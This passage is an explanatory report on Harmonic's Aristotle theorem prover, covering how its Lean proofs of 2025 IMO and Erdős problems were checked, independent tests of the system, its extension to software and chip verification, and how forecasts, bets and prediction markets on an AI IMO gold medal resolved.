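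On the strictest reading, then, only Problems 1 and 5 have formally verified solutions. This is an inference from Myers's rule and Meiburg's counts, as Myers gave no tally. The result would still earn a gold medal, because a human marker would be unlikely to deduct points for not proving that 8 is 2³. But this reading contradicts Harmonic's claim, which The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025) reports, that Aristotle was the first AI system to formally verify all its solutions. Harmonic also claimed that this eliminated the need for human review, but Morrison's review was a human review.

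### What human markers and the kernel can miss

A human marker works from the official problem, so there is no risk of a faulty Lean translation, but the marker may overlook a false step. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes an example. ChatGPT had drafted a proof that needed a certain map to be injective, meaning that it never sends two different elements to the same place. In one case the map wasn't injective, and the mathematicians didn't notice. They gave the draft to Aristotle, which returned a complete Lean proof. They noticed the mistake only then, and were confused because a false argument seemed to have passed the check. When they translated the Lean proof back into prose, they found that Aristotle had replaced the map with a variation that worked. The paper now uses Aristotle's map.

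The human readers were wrong to disagree with the kernel's result. Still, the mathematicians had a verified proof of their own theorem without knowing how the proof worked.

Human checking is also slow, and AI systems produce many wrong proofs. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), Google DeepMind graded 200 AI-written solutions to open problems and judged only 6.5% of them "meaningfully correct".

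Some developers have adopted stricter checks since the Olympiad. Axiom Math published Lean proofs of all 12 problems from the December 2025 Putnam contest, eight of them found by the end of the competition and four in the following days. All 12 pass SafeVerify, a program that compares each finished proof with a separate file of statements and rejects any extra axioms. It comes from GasStationManager, a forum user who argued in the July thread that known exploits make it necessary to check `native_decide` proofs by hand, and who now co-leads development of Axiom's prover. SafeVerify would have flagged both the mismatched statements and the extra axiom in Harmonic's files. People still have to check that the reference statements match the problems.

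### Public release and the Erdős problems

Harmonic opened Aristotle to outsiders through an app in July 2025, began registration for early access in September, and later added an API that lets other people's software use the system. During training, Aristotle had already proved several theorems missing from Mathlib, including the fact that a matrix's eigenvalues are the roots of its characteristic polynomial.

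Aristotle's best-known results are on problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. There are well over a thousand of them, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website. In late November 2025 Boris Alexeev, a Harmonic mathematician according to Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, ran Aristotle on Problem 124, which is about writing integers as sums of distinct powers of given numbers. Within hours it found a proof and wrote it in Lean, with no human argument to follow. Tenev announced that mathematical superintelligence was "getting closer by the minute".

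Bloom was less impressed. In Nguyễn's thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), he confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question, but Erdős had asked two versions of it. The harder version is in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and Aristotle's proof appears to have no bearing on it. Aristotle solved the easier version, which comes from two obscure 1997 problem collections where Erdős may have miswritten the question. Tao explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem follows from a known result. Bloom thought the problem was about as hard as one in a mathematical competition and doubted that many people had thought seriously about it. The formal statement therefore matched the wording on the website, but perhaps not the question Erdős meant to ask.

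Problem 728 came closer to a real research result. It concerns integers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. The question is whether a + b can exceed n by roughly a multiple of log n. The wording on the website set no upper limit on the excess, which made the problem trivial. If a = b = n, both expressions equal n!·n!, so one divides the other. The kernel would accept a Lean proof of that version, even though the proof would contain no new mathematics.

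According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Kevin Barreto announced a proof on 4 January 2026, while the problem's intended meaning was still unclear. The proof was based on an informal argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which Aristotle had translated into Lean. GPT-5.2 Pro then supplied an argument for a tighter version of the problem, and Aristotle produced a Lean proof of it on 6 January. Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the result.

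In the final theorem, a and b are both close to n/2, and the excess lies between two chosen multiples of log n. The website's entry, reproduced in *Open-access mathematical research insights*, says that this "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended". Google DeepMind's independent formal statement, *Erdős Problem 728*, also requires both limits.

The website credits the result to Barreto and ChatGPT, while the write-up calls the proof Aristotle's. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* quotes Tao as saying that AI solved the problem "more or less autonomously". The write-up suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro produced the mathematical idea and Aristotle made sure that it worked.

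It is hard to judge Aristotle's ability from these successes because the number of failures is unknown. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems that put the success rate at 1% to 2% in early 2026. In July 2025, Myers asked Harmonic to commit to publishing its failures alongside any open problem it solved, but Achim's reply did not address this request. A benchmark now makes the number of failures known by fixing the problems in advance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and gave each of five AI models a budget of $300 per problem to settle them in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the problems, or 3%.

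### Independent tests

*Euclean*, a paper by outside researchers, used a language model to translate geometry problems into Lean and tested Aristotle on a random sample of 100. Aristotle proved 25 and left 19 unresolved. The other 56 were excluded because Aristotle refuted them, a translation error had made them trivial, or they had a concrete counterexample. The translation went wrong in over half of the sample, so 25% isn't Aristotle's success rate, and the test is more informative about automatic translation than about Aristotle. Some of the 25 proved statements may also be mistranslations, since a mistranslated statement can still be true.

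Lau (2026), in *Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, gave Aristotle the hardest problem of the 2009 Olympiad. A grasshopper makes n jumps of different lengths, and the task is to order them so that it never lands on any of n − 1 forbidden points. After about eight hours, Aristotle had proved four lemmas. One states that the last landing point is the sum of all the jumps, and the other three concern the effect of swapping two neighboring jumps. It had not proved the theorem, which still ended in `sorry`. The missing step was to count how many forbidden points these swaps imply. Lean accepts a file with a `sorry` in it, so a user who checked only that the file compiled could have mistaken it for a solution. Aristotle's summary did state clearly that the proof was incomplete.

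*LeanMarathon* presents a rival system for formalizing whole research papers and reports that Aristotle failed on both test papers after tens of hours. Developers have an incentive to choose tests that suit their own system, and two papers are a small sample. Aristotle has done better on shorter papers. *A counterexample to a conjecture of Sárközy on sums and products* (2026) used Aristotle to formalize all four of its main results.

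### From theorems to software and chips

On 27 October 2026 Harmonic extended Aristotle to programs in C and chip designs in the circuit-description language Verilog. Customers pay by usage, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. Harmonic's product page for *Aristotle* describes the process. A compiler that uses no AI translates the customer's code into Lean. The customer can write the properties to check as assertions in the code, or describe them in English and have an AI model write the theorem. Aristotle then marks each property as proved, refuted or unresolved. It lists the assumptions behind each proof and gives a counterexample the customer can run for each refutation.

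This is an honest way to report results, but it makes the translation problem worse. At the Olympiad, mathematicians wrote the statements and the whole Lean community could read them. Here an AI model may write the statement, and perhaps only one engineer will read it. The page's example is Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read a server's memory by sending a short message and declaring it to be long. The property, stated in English, is that the response is never longer than the request. If the AI model mistakenly wrote a theorem about the declared length, Lean could prove it even though the code still had the bug. Customers also have to trust Harmonic's compiler, which always gives the same output for the same code, but that output could be wrong.

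Most evidence of how well the product works comes from Harmonic and its customers. DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, said that Aristotle reproduced an algorithm from its plasma control system in four hours, working from one research paper and a 254-word prompt, and verified the safety of the C code. Harmonic says that Aristotle found bugs 110,000 clock cycles deep in a design by the chip company Tensordyne. Neither claim includes a count of what Aristotle missed or left unresolved.

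### The "no hallucinations" guarantee

In July 2025 Achim told the news site TechCrunch that within quantitative domains "we actually do guarantee that there's no hallucinations". The record supports him on completed Lean proofs. None of the cases above involves a completed proof from Aristotle that turned out to be wrong, and Aristotle reported its failure on the grasshopper problem.

The guarantee doesn't cover the theorem's meaning or any English text that accompanies the code, because the kernel checks neither. In cod1r's thread *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, a Harmonic employee wrote that a Lean proof leaves no doubt "assuming you have formalized the statement correctly". Problem 124 and the *Euclean* sample show how much can depend on that condition.

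A system can also benefit from the check without searching for proofs in Lean. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples*, ChatGPT drafted the proof in prose, and Aristotle replaced the faulty map when it turned the draft into Lean. A general model also found the argument for Problem 728, which Aristotle then formalized. The user of a general model can therefore have a prover such as Aristotle formalize the finished argument and get much of the reliability that Harmonic advertised in 2025.

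## Whether the result met earlier challenges, forecasts and bets

In 2019, six years before Harmonic announced its result, a group of researchers proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that could win a gold medal. To avoid arguments about scoring, they suggested a "formal-to-formal" contest, in which the AI receives each problem in Lean and has to return a proof in Lean. Forecasters later made bets and set up prediction markets on the same goal, usually with slightly different terms, and those differences determined who won.

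### Aristotle under the Grand Challenge rules

Because Aristotle works in Lean, it comes closer to meeting the Grand Challenge than OpenAI's or Google's model, but it does not satisfy the proposed rules.

| Proposed rule | What is known about Aristotle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI receives the problems in Lean | Harmonic's staff translated Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5; a separate solver handled Problem 2, on geometry | Met, except for Problem 2 |
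| The AI returns proofs that Lean's kernel can check | Problem 2 has no Lean proof; the proofs of Problems 3 and 4 use `native_decide` | Met for Problems 1 and 5 only |
| The kernel can check each proof in 10 minutes | The files are public, so anyone can time the check | Undisclosed |
| 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, with unlimited computing power | Harmonic gave no running time | Undisclosed |
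| No internet access | Harmonic described programming tools but not whether they were offline | Undisclosed |
| Open source and public before the first day | A beta app opened on 28 July, 13 days after the first paper | Not met |
| Easy to reproduce | Outsiders can recheck the proofs but can't rerun the search that found them | Not met |
| Enough points for gold, with no partial credit | Four Lean proofs earn 28 points; the cutoff was 35 | Not met |

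The last row is the least obvious because Harmonic's five solutions are worth 35 points only if Problem 2 counts. Without it the total is 28, which would have missed gold in 2025 and fallen one point short in 2024. A judge who also rejected proofs that use `native_decide` would award 14.

That scoring is harsh, and the organizers might not have insisted on it. They never settled how to encode the problems, and their page describes the rules as "only a preliminary proposal". Failing the open-source rule is harder to excuse. If Harmonic had released its system before the contest, anyone could have run it on the new problems and checked the three "undisclosed" entries: how long it takes, whether it needs the internet and whether people help it.

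On 21 July 2025, a week before Harmonic's announcement, Google's result led Lean users to argue about how binding the rules were, because it used prose proofs and a proprietary model. One participant in Thaman's thread wrote that formal rules "were never officially established" and suggested relaxing both the open-source and the Lean requirements. Kevin Buzzard answered that he wanted to promote theorem provers and open-source methods, and that the intent had been "absolutely to demand" both. Another participant objected to waiving criteria after the fact.

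Buzzard is right about the intent, and the other participant is right that nobody had finalized the rules. Either way, Aristotle does not meet the challenge unless the organizers stop requiring open source, which was half of what Buzzard wanted to promote.

### An 8% forecast against a 16% forecast

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on the risks of advanced AI, disagree about how abruptly AI will progress. In November 2021 they looked for a question that would test this disagreement within a few years. At the time, the forecasting site Metaculus gave the Grand Challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this was far too low and put the chance at 16% or more.

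Christiano (2022) recorded his forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022, so that both men could adjust them and state in advance what they would learn from the result. He had first put the chance of an AI winning gold at 4%. He then went through ten past papers, imagining a very impressive automated prover, and thought gold looked possible on two and tough but possible on four more. He also found that he had underestimated how often solving four of the six problems is enough for gold. He raised his forecast for gold to 8% and put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem.

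They staked no money. The winner would gain "epistemic credit", a measure of how much more an observer should trust one forecaster than the other. The calculation compares the probabilities that the two gave to whatever happened, and takes the logarithm to base 2 of the ratio:

```
Gold:     log2(0.16 / 0.08) = log2(2)      = 1 bit to Yudkowsky
No gold:  log2(0.92 / 0.84) = log2(1.095)  ≈ 0.13 bit to Christiano
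```

An observer who trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally beforehand would, after a gold medal, give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight and Christiano one-third. Without a gold medal, the split would be about 52 to 48 in Christiano's favor. The shifts are unequal because a forecaster who gives gold an 8% chance already expects not to see it, and so gets little credit when it doesn't happen. By his own probabilities, each man expected to outscore the other slightly, by 0.04 to 0.05 bits.

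A commenter objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too strong a response to one question that neither man had studied much, and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. He moved the passage about weights to a footnote and wrote that it would be reasonable not to update much either way. I think the commenter was right, because the formula measures how well two forecasts did, and the two men had arrived at them within days.

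Christiano expected to learn more about AI than about Yudkowsky. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI capabilities, from 30% to 50%. These probabilities would rise less if an AI won gold in only some of the four years from 2022 to 2025 and never solved the hardest problems, which is what happened.

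### What it took for Christiano to concede

The two men's forecasts had different deadlines. Yudkowsky called the Grand Challenge's open-source condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his forecast to be about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the contest. He later said he would have put the probability at about 10% if companies had until the end of the year to try the 2025 problems.

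Before the 2025 contest, Christiano stated his criterion in a comment on the play-money prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* on Manifold. He would concede after a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had solved enough of that year's problems for gold. Proofs could be formal or informal, and the system had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours. Companies could grade their own prose proofs as long as the grading looked defensible. They couldn't adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best.

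For formal systems, he added that the translation must not make a problem easier and that the AI had to find any answer the problem asked for. If a company did not disclose its running time, he would ask for it. If he got no answer and the design seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computing, he would assume that the AI had taken too long.

Aristotle does reasonably well on most of these conditions. A language model within Harmonic's system found the answers. The system's test-time training seems to be part of its design rather than a later adjustment, since Harmonic had tried the method before the contest. The obstacle is that Harmonic has not disclosed the running time, which matters because Christiano had in mind just this sort of system, one that runs many copies of its reasoning in parallel. Unless Harmonic gave him a figure privately, Aristotle's result would not have obliged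 him to concede.

Aristotle's result wasn't needed to win the bet with Christiano. Google DeepMind's model finished within the time limit and the IMO's president confirmed its score, so it met every condition that outsiders can check. OpenAI's result probably counts too, since Christiano had agreed to accept a company's own grading and OpenAI published its proofs. Seed-Prover would not have counted because it spent three days on four problems.

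In January 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of gold at more than 80%. A copy of the market's page from shortly before the contest shows 45%, and the figure rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. According to a later comment under Christiano's post, the market then resolved YES, "with Paul confirming". This report is second-hand, but it fits both Christiano's published criterion and the market's rule that an acknowledgment from either man was enough.

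Some copies of the market page are labeled "resolved Dec 9" with the outcome "N/A", which seems to contradict this. The label can't describe the result, because it was already there in January 2025, while people were still trading. It probably belongs to a parallel sweepstakes version. According to a reply on Manifold, the site had launched that version hastily, and the criteria weren't good enough for it.

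### The hardest problem

Christiano had given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and that outcome did not occur. He had defined the hardest problem in advance as Problem 6, but Problem 3 would count instead if Problem 6 was geometry, or if Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. In 2025 Problem 6 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest, and none of the systems announced that July solved it.

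The second exception mattered in 2024, when AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which only five contestants managed. That problem was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics, so Problem 3 was the one that counted under Christiano's rule, and AlphaProof did not solve it. AlphaProof also took far longer than the rules allowed. Someone who had bet simply on an AI solving Problem 6 would still have had a good argument that they had won.

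Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano gets no credit for being right about it. Christiano's reasoning was partly wrong. He expected any gold to come from a fairly traditional automated prover in a year when 28 points were enough, but language models writing prose won gold in a year that required 35. He also thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems that need a fresh idea, and he was right about that at least through July 2025.

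One commenter anticipated this in 2022, arguing that Christiano had put the probabilities of winning gold and of solving the hardest problem much too close together. The commenter was a former IMO silver medalist who had served on the jury of another hard contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics. He reasoned that a machine could collect points on geometry and other problems solvable by brute calculation, and then need only one or two more solutions for gold, but that none of this would help it solve the hardest problem.

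### How the wording decided other forecasts

*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes a series of median forecasts for the year of the first AI gold. The median was 2043 in July 2021 and 2029 a year later. It then fell to 2028 and, in July 2024, to 2026, which was still one year too late.

Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) covers only open-source systems, so it was still open in autumn 2025, when several gold-level results were already public. The estimate at that time was 28 August 2026. During the 2021 debate, one participant guessed that most Metaculus forecasters had overlooked the open-source condition and would have given later dates if someone had pointed it out.

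Two play-money markets on Manifold about the 2025 contest differed in much the same way. *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* required human time limits and no internet access, but allowed closed models and proofs in either form. It stood at 52% before the contest, and OpenAI's and Google's announcements fit its terms. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) depended on whether outsiders could get the same result with a model already available to at least some of them. It resolved NO on 29 July, the day after Harmonic's livestream.

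Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists a real-money market with about $1 million in trading volume and 929 traders. The market's description begins by saying it will resolve YES if "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of 2025. It then names two sources that have to show this, the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize. The trading firm XTX Markets funds the AIMO Prize, which reserves its main award for a publicly shared model. The Grand Challenge also requires openness, and one participant in Thaman's thread had described it as "sort of dead". None of the closed systems in the news could win under either set of rules. Around January 2026, six months after the IMO's president had confirmed a gold-medal score, YES shares were selling for 0.1 cents and NO shares for 99.9 cents, so traders were almost certain that the market would resolve NO.

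Anyone who bought YES because of the headline had reason to feel cheated, but the traders who read the second half of the rules were right. The market for the following year uses the same two sources. In June 2026, before that year's contest, YES cost 82 cents in Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, so traders clearly thought the terms could be met.

In April 2026, Manifold's market *Open-Source AI model gets perfect IMO 2026 score* stood at 43%. A comment there lists DeepSeek-Math-V2, an open-weight model, among the systems with a gold-level score on the 2025 problems. An open model that can score at that level removes the largest obstacle to winning the Grand Challenge, but it would also have to work in Lean and be public before the contest it is tested on.

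*I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a private bet with simpler terms, in which a forecaster staked $500 against Michael Vassar. Going by the title alone, the forecaster would have won with the July 2025 results, a year before the deadline. One commenter put the chance at 30% to 35% for an AI that had not trained on earlier contest questions. The reply was that training on old papers is fair because human contestants do it too, and that requiring the most recent contest already keeps the test problems out of the training data.

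### Did the gold medal reveal anything new?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that we learned little from the 2025 contest, based on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. Chen's scale runs in steps of five, and he rated the six problems at 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. Only one earlier contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. The sixth problem was one of only three in that period to reach 50.

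AI systems had already solved problems rated above 25. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO, and in May 2025 Google reported that a version of Gemini had solved one rated 30 from the American national Olympiad. When the independent project MathArena tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the public could already use, the model solved the 2025 IMO problem rated 25 in one of four tries, though each try involved choosing among 32 candidate solutions.

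*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces a forecast that Greg Burnham, who covers mathematics for Epoch AI, made before the contest. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, mostly because the exam might contain few hard combinatorics problems, and warned that such a gold "wouldn't be much of an update". He acknowledged that he got the type of system wrong, since he hadn't expected language models to write proofs this well so soon.

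The argument's weak point is that Chen rates problems by how hard they are for people. Problem 1 has the lowest rating, yet no publicly available model solved it in MathArena's tests. Human contestants see at a glance that removing a line along the side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The language models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove this, Seed-Prover missed the deadline over the same problem, and Aristotle's proof of it was very long. Problem 1 was one of the harder problems for machines, and solving it was progress that the ratings don't reflect.

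Solving five problems in one attempt is also harder than occasionally solving one such problem. A system with an independent 80% chance of solving each problem would solve all five only about a third of the time. Epoch AI agrees and considers reliability the real achievement of OpenAI's and Google's models, which each had a single submission and left no logical gaps.

The market prices aren't strong evidence against Epoch AI's view. Traders who gave gold a 45% chance in July had to guess how capable the models were, how hard the exam would be, and whether any company would keep to the time limit. The exam's difficulty may have mattered most. More than 15% of contestants solved Problem 3, by Burnham's count a higher share than for any Problem 3 in the previous ten years. If the organizers had chosen a Problem 3 of typical difficulty, the same systems might have fallen short of gold, and Christiano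 might have won his eighth of a bit.

Epoch AI's argument counts more against Aristotle than against the language models. According to a footnote, Aristotle solved no IMO problem harder than the hardest one solved the year before by AlphaProof, which also worked in Lean. Harmonic also can't take as much credit for reliability, because OpenAI's and Google's models had to judge for themselves whether a proof was sound before submitting it, while Aristotle could make any number of failed attempts and use Lean to reject them.
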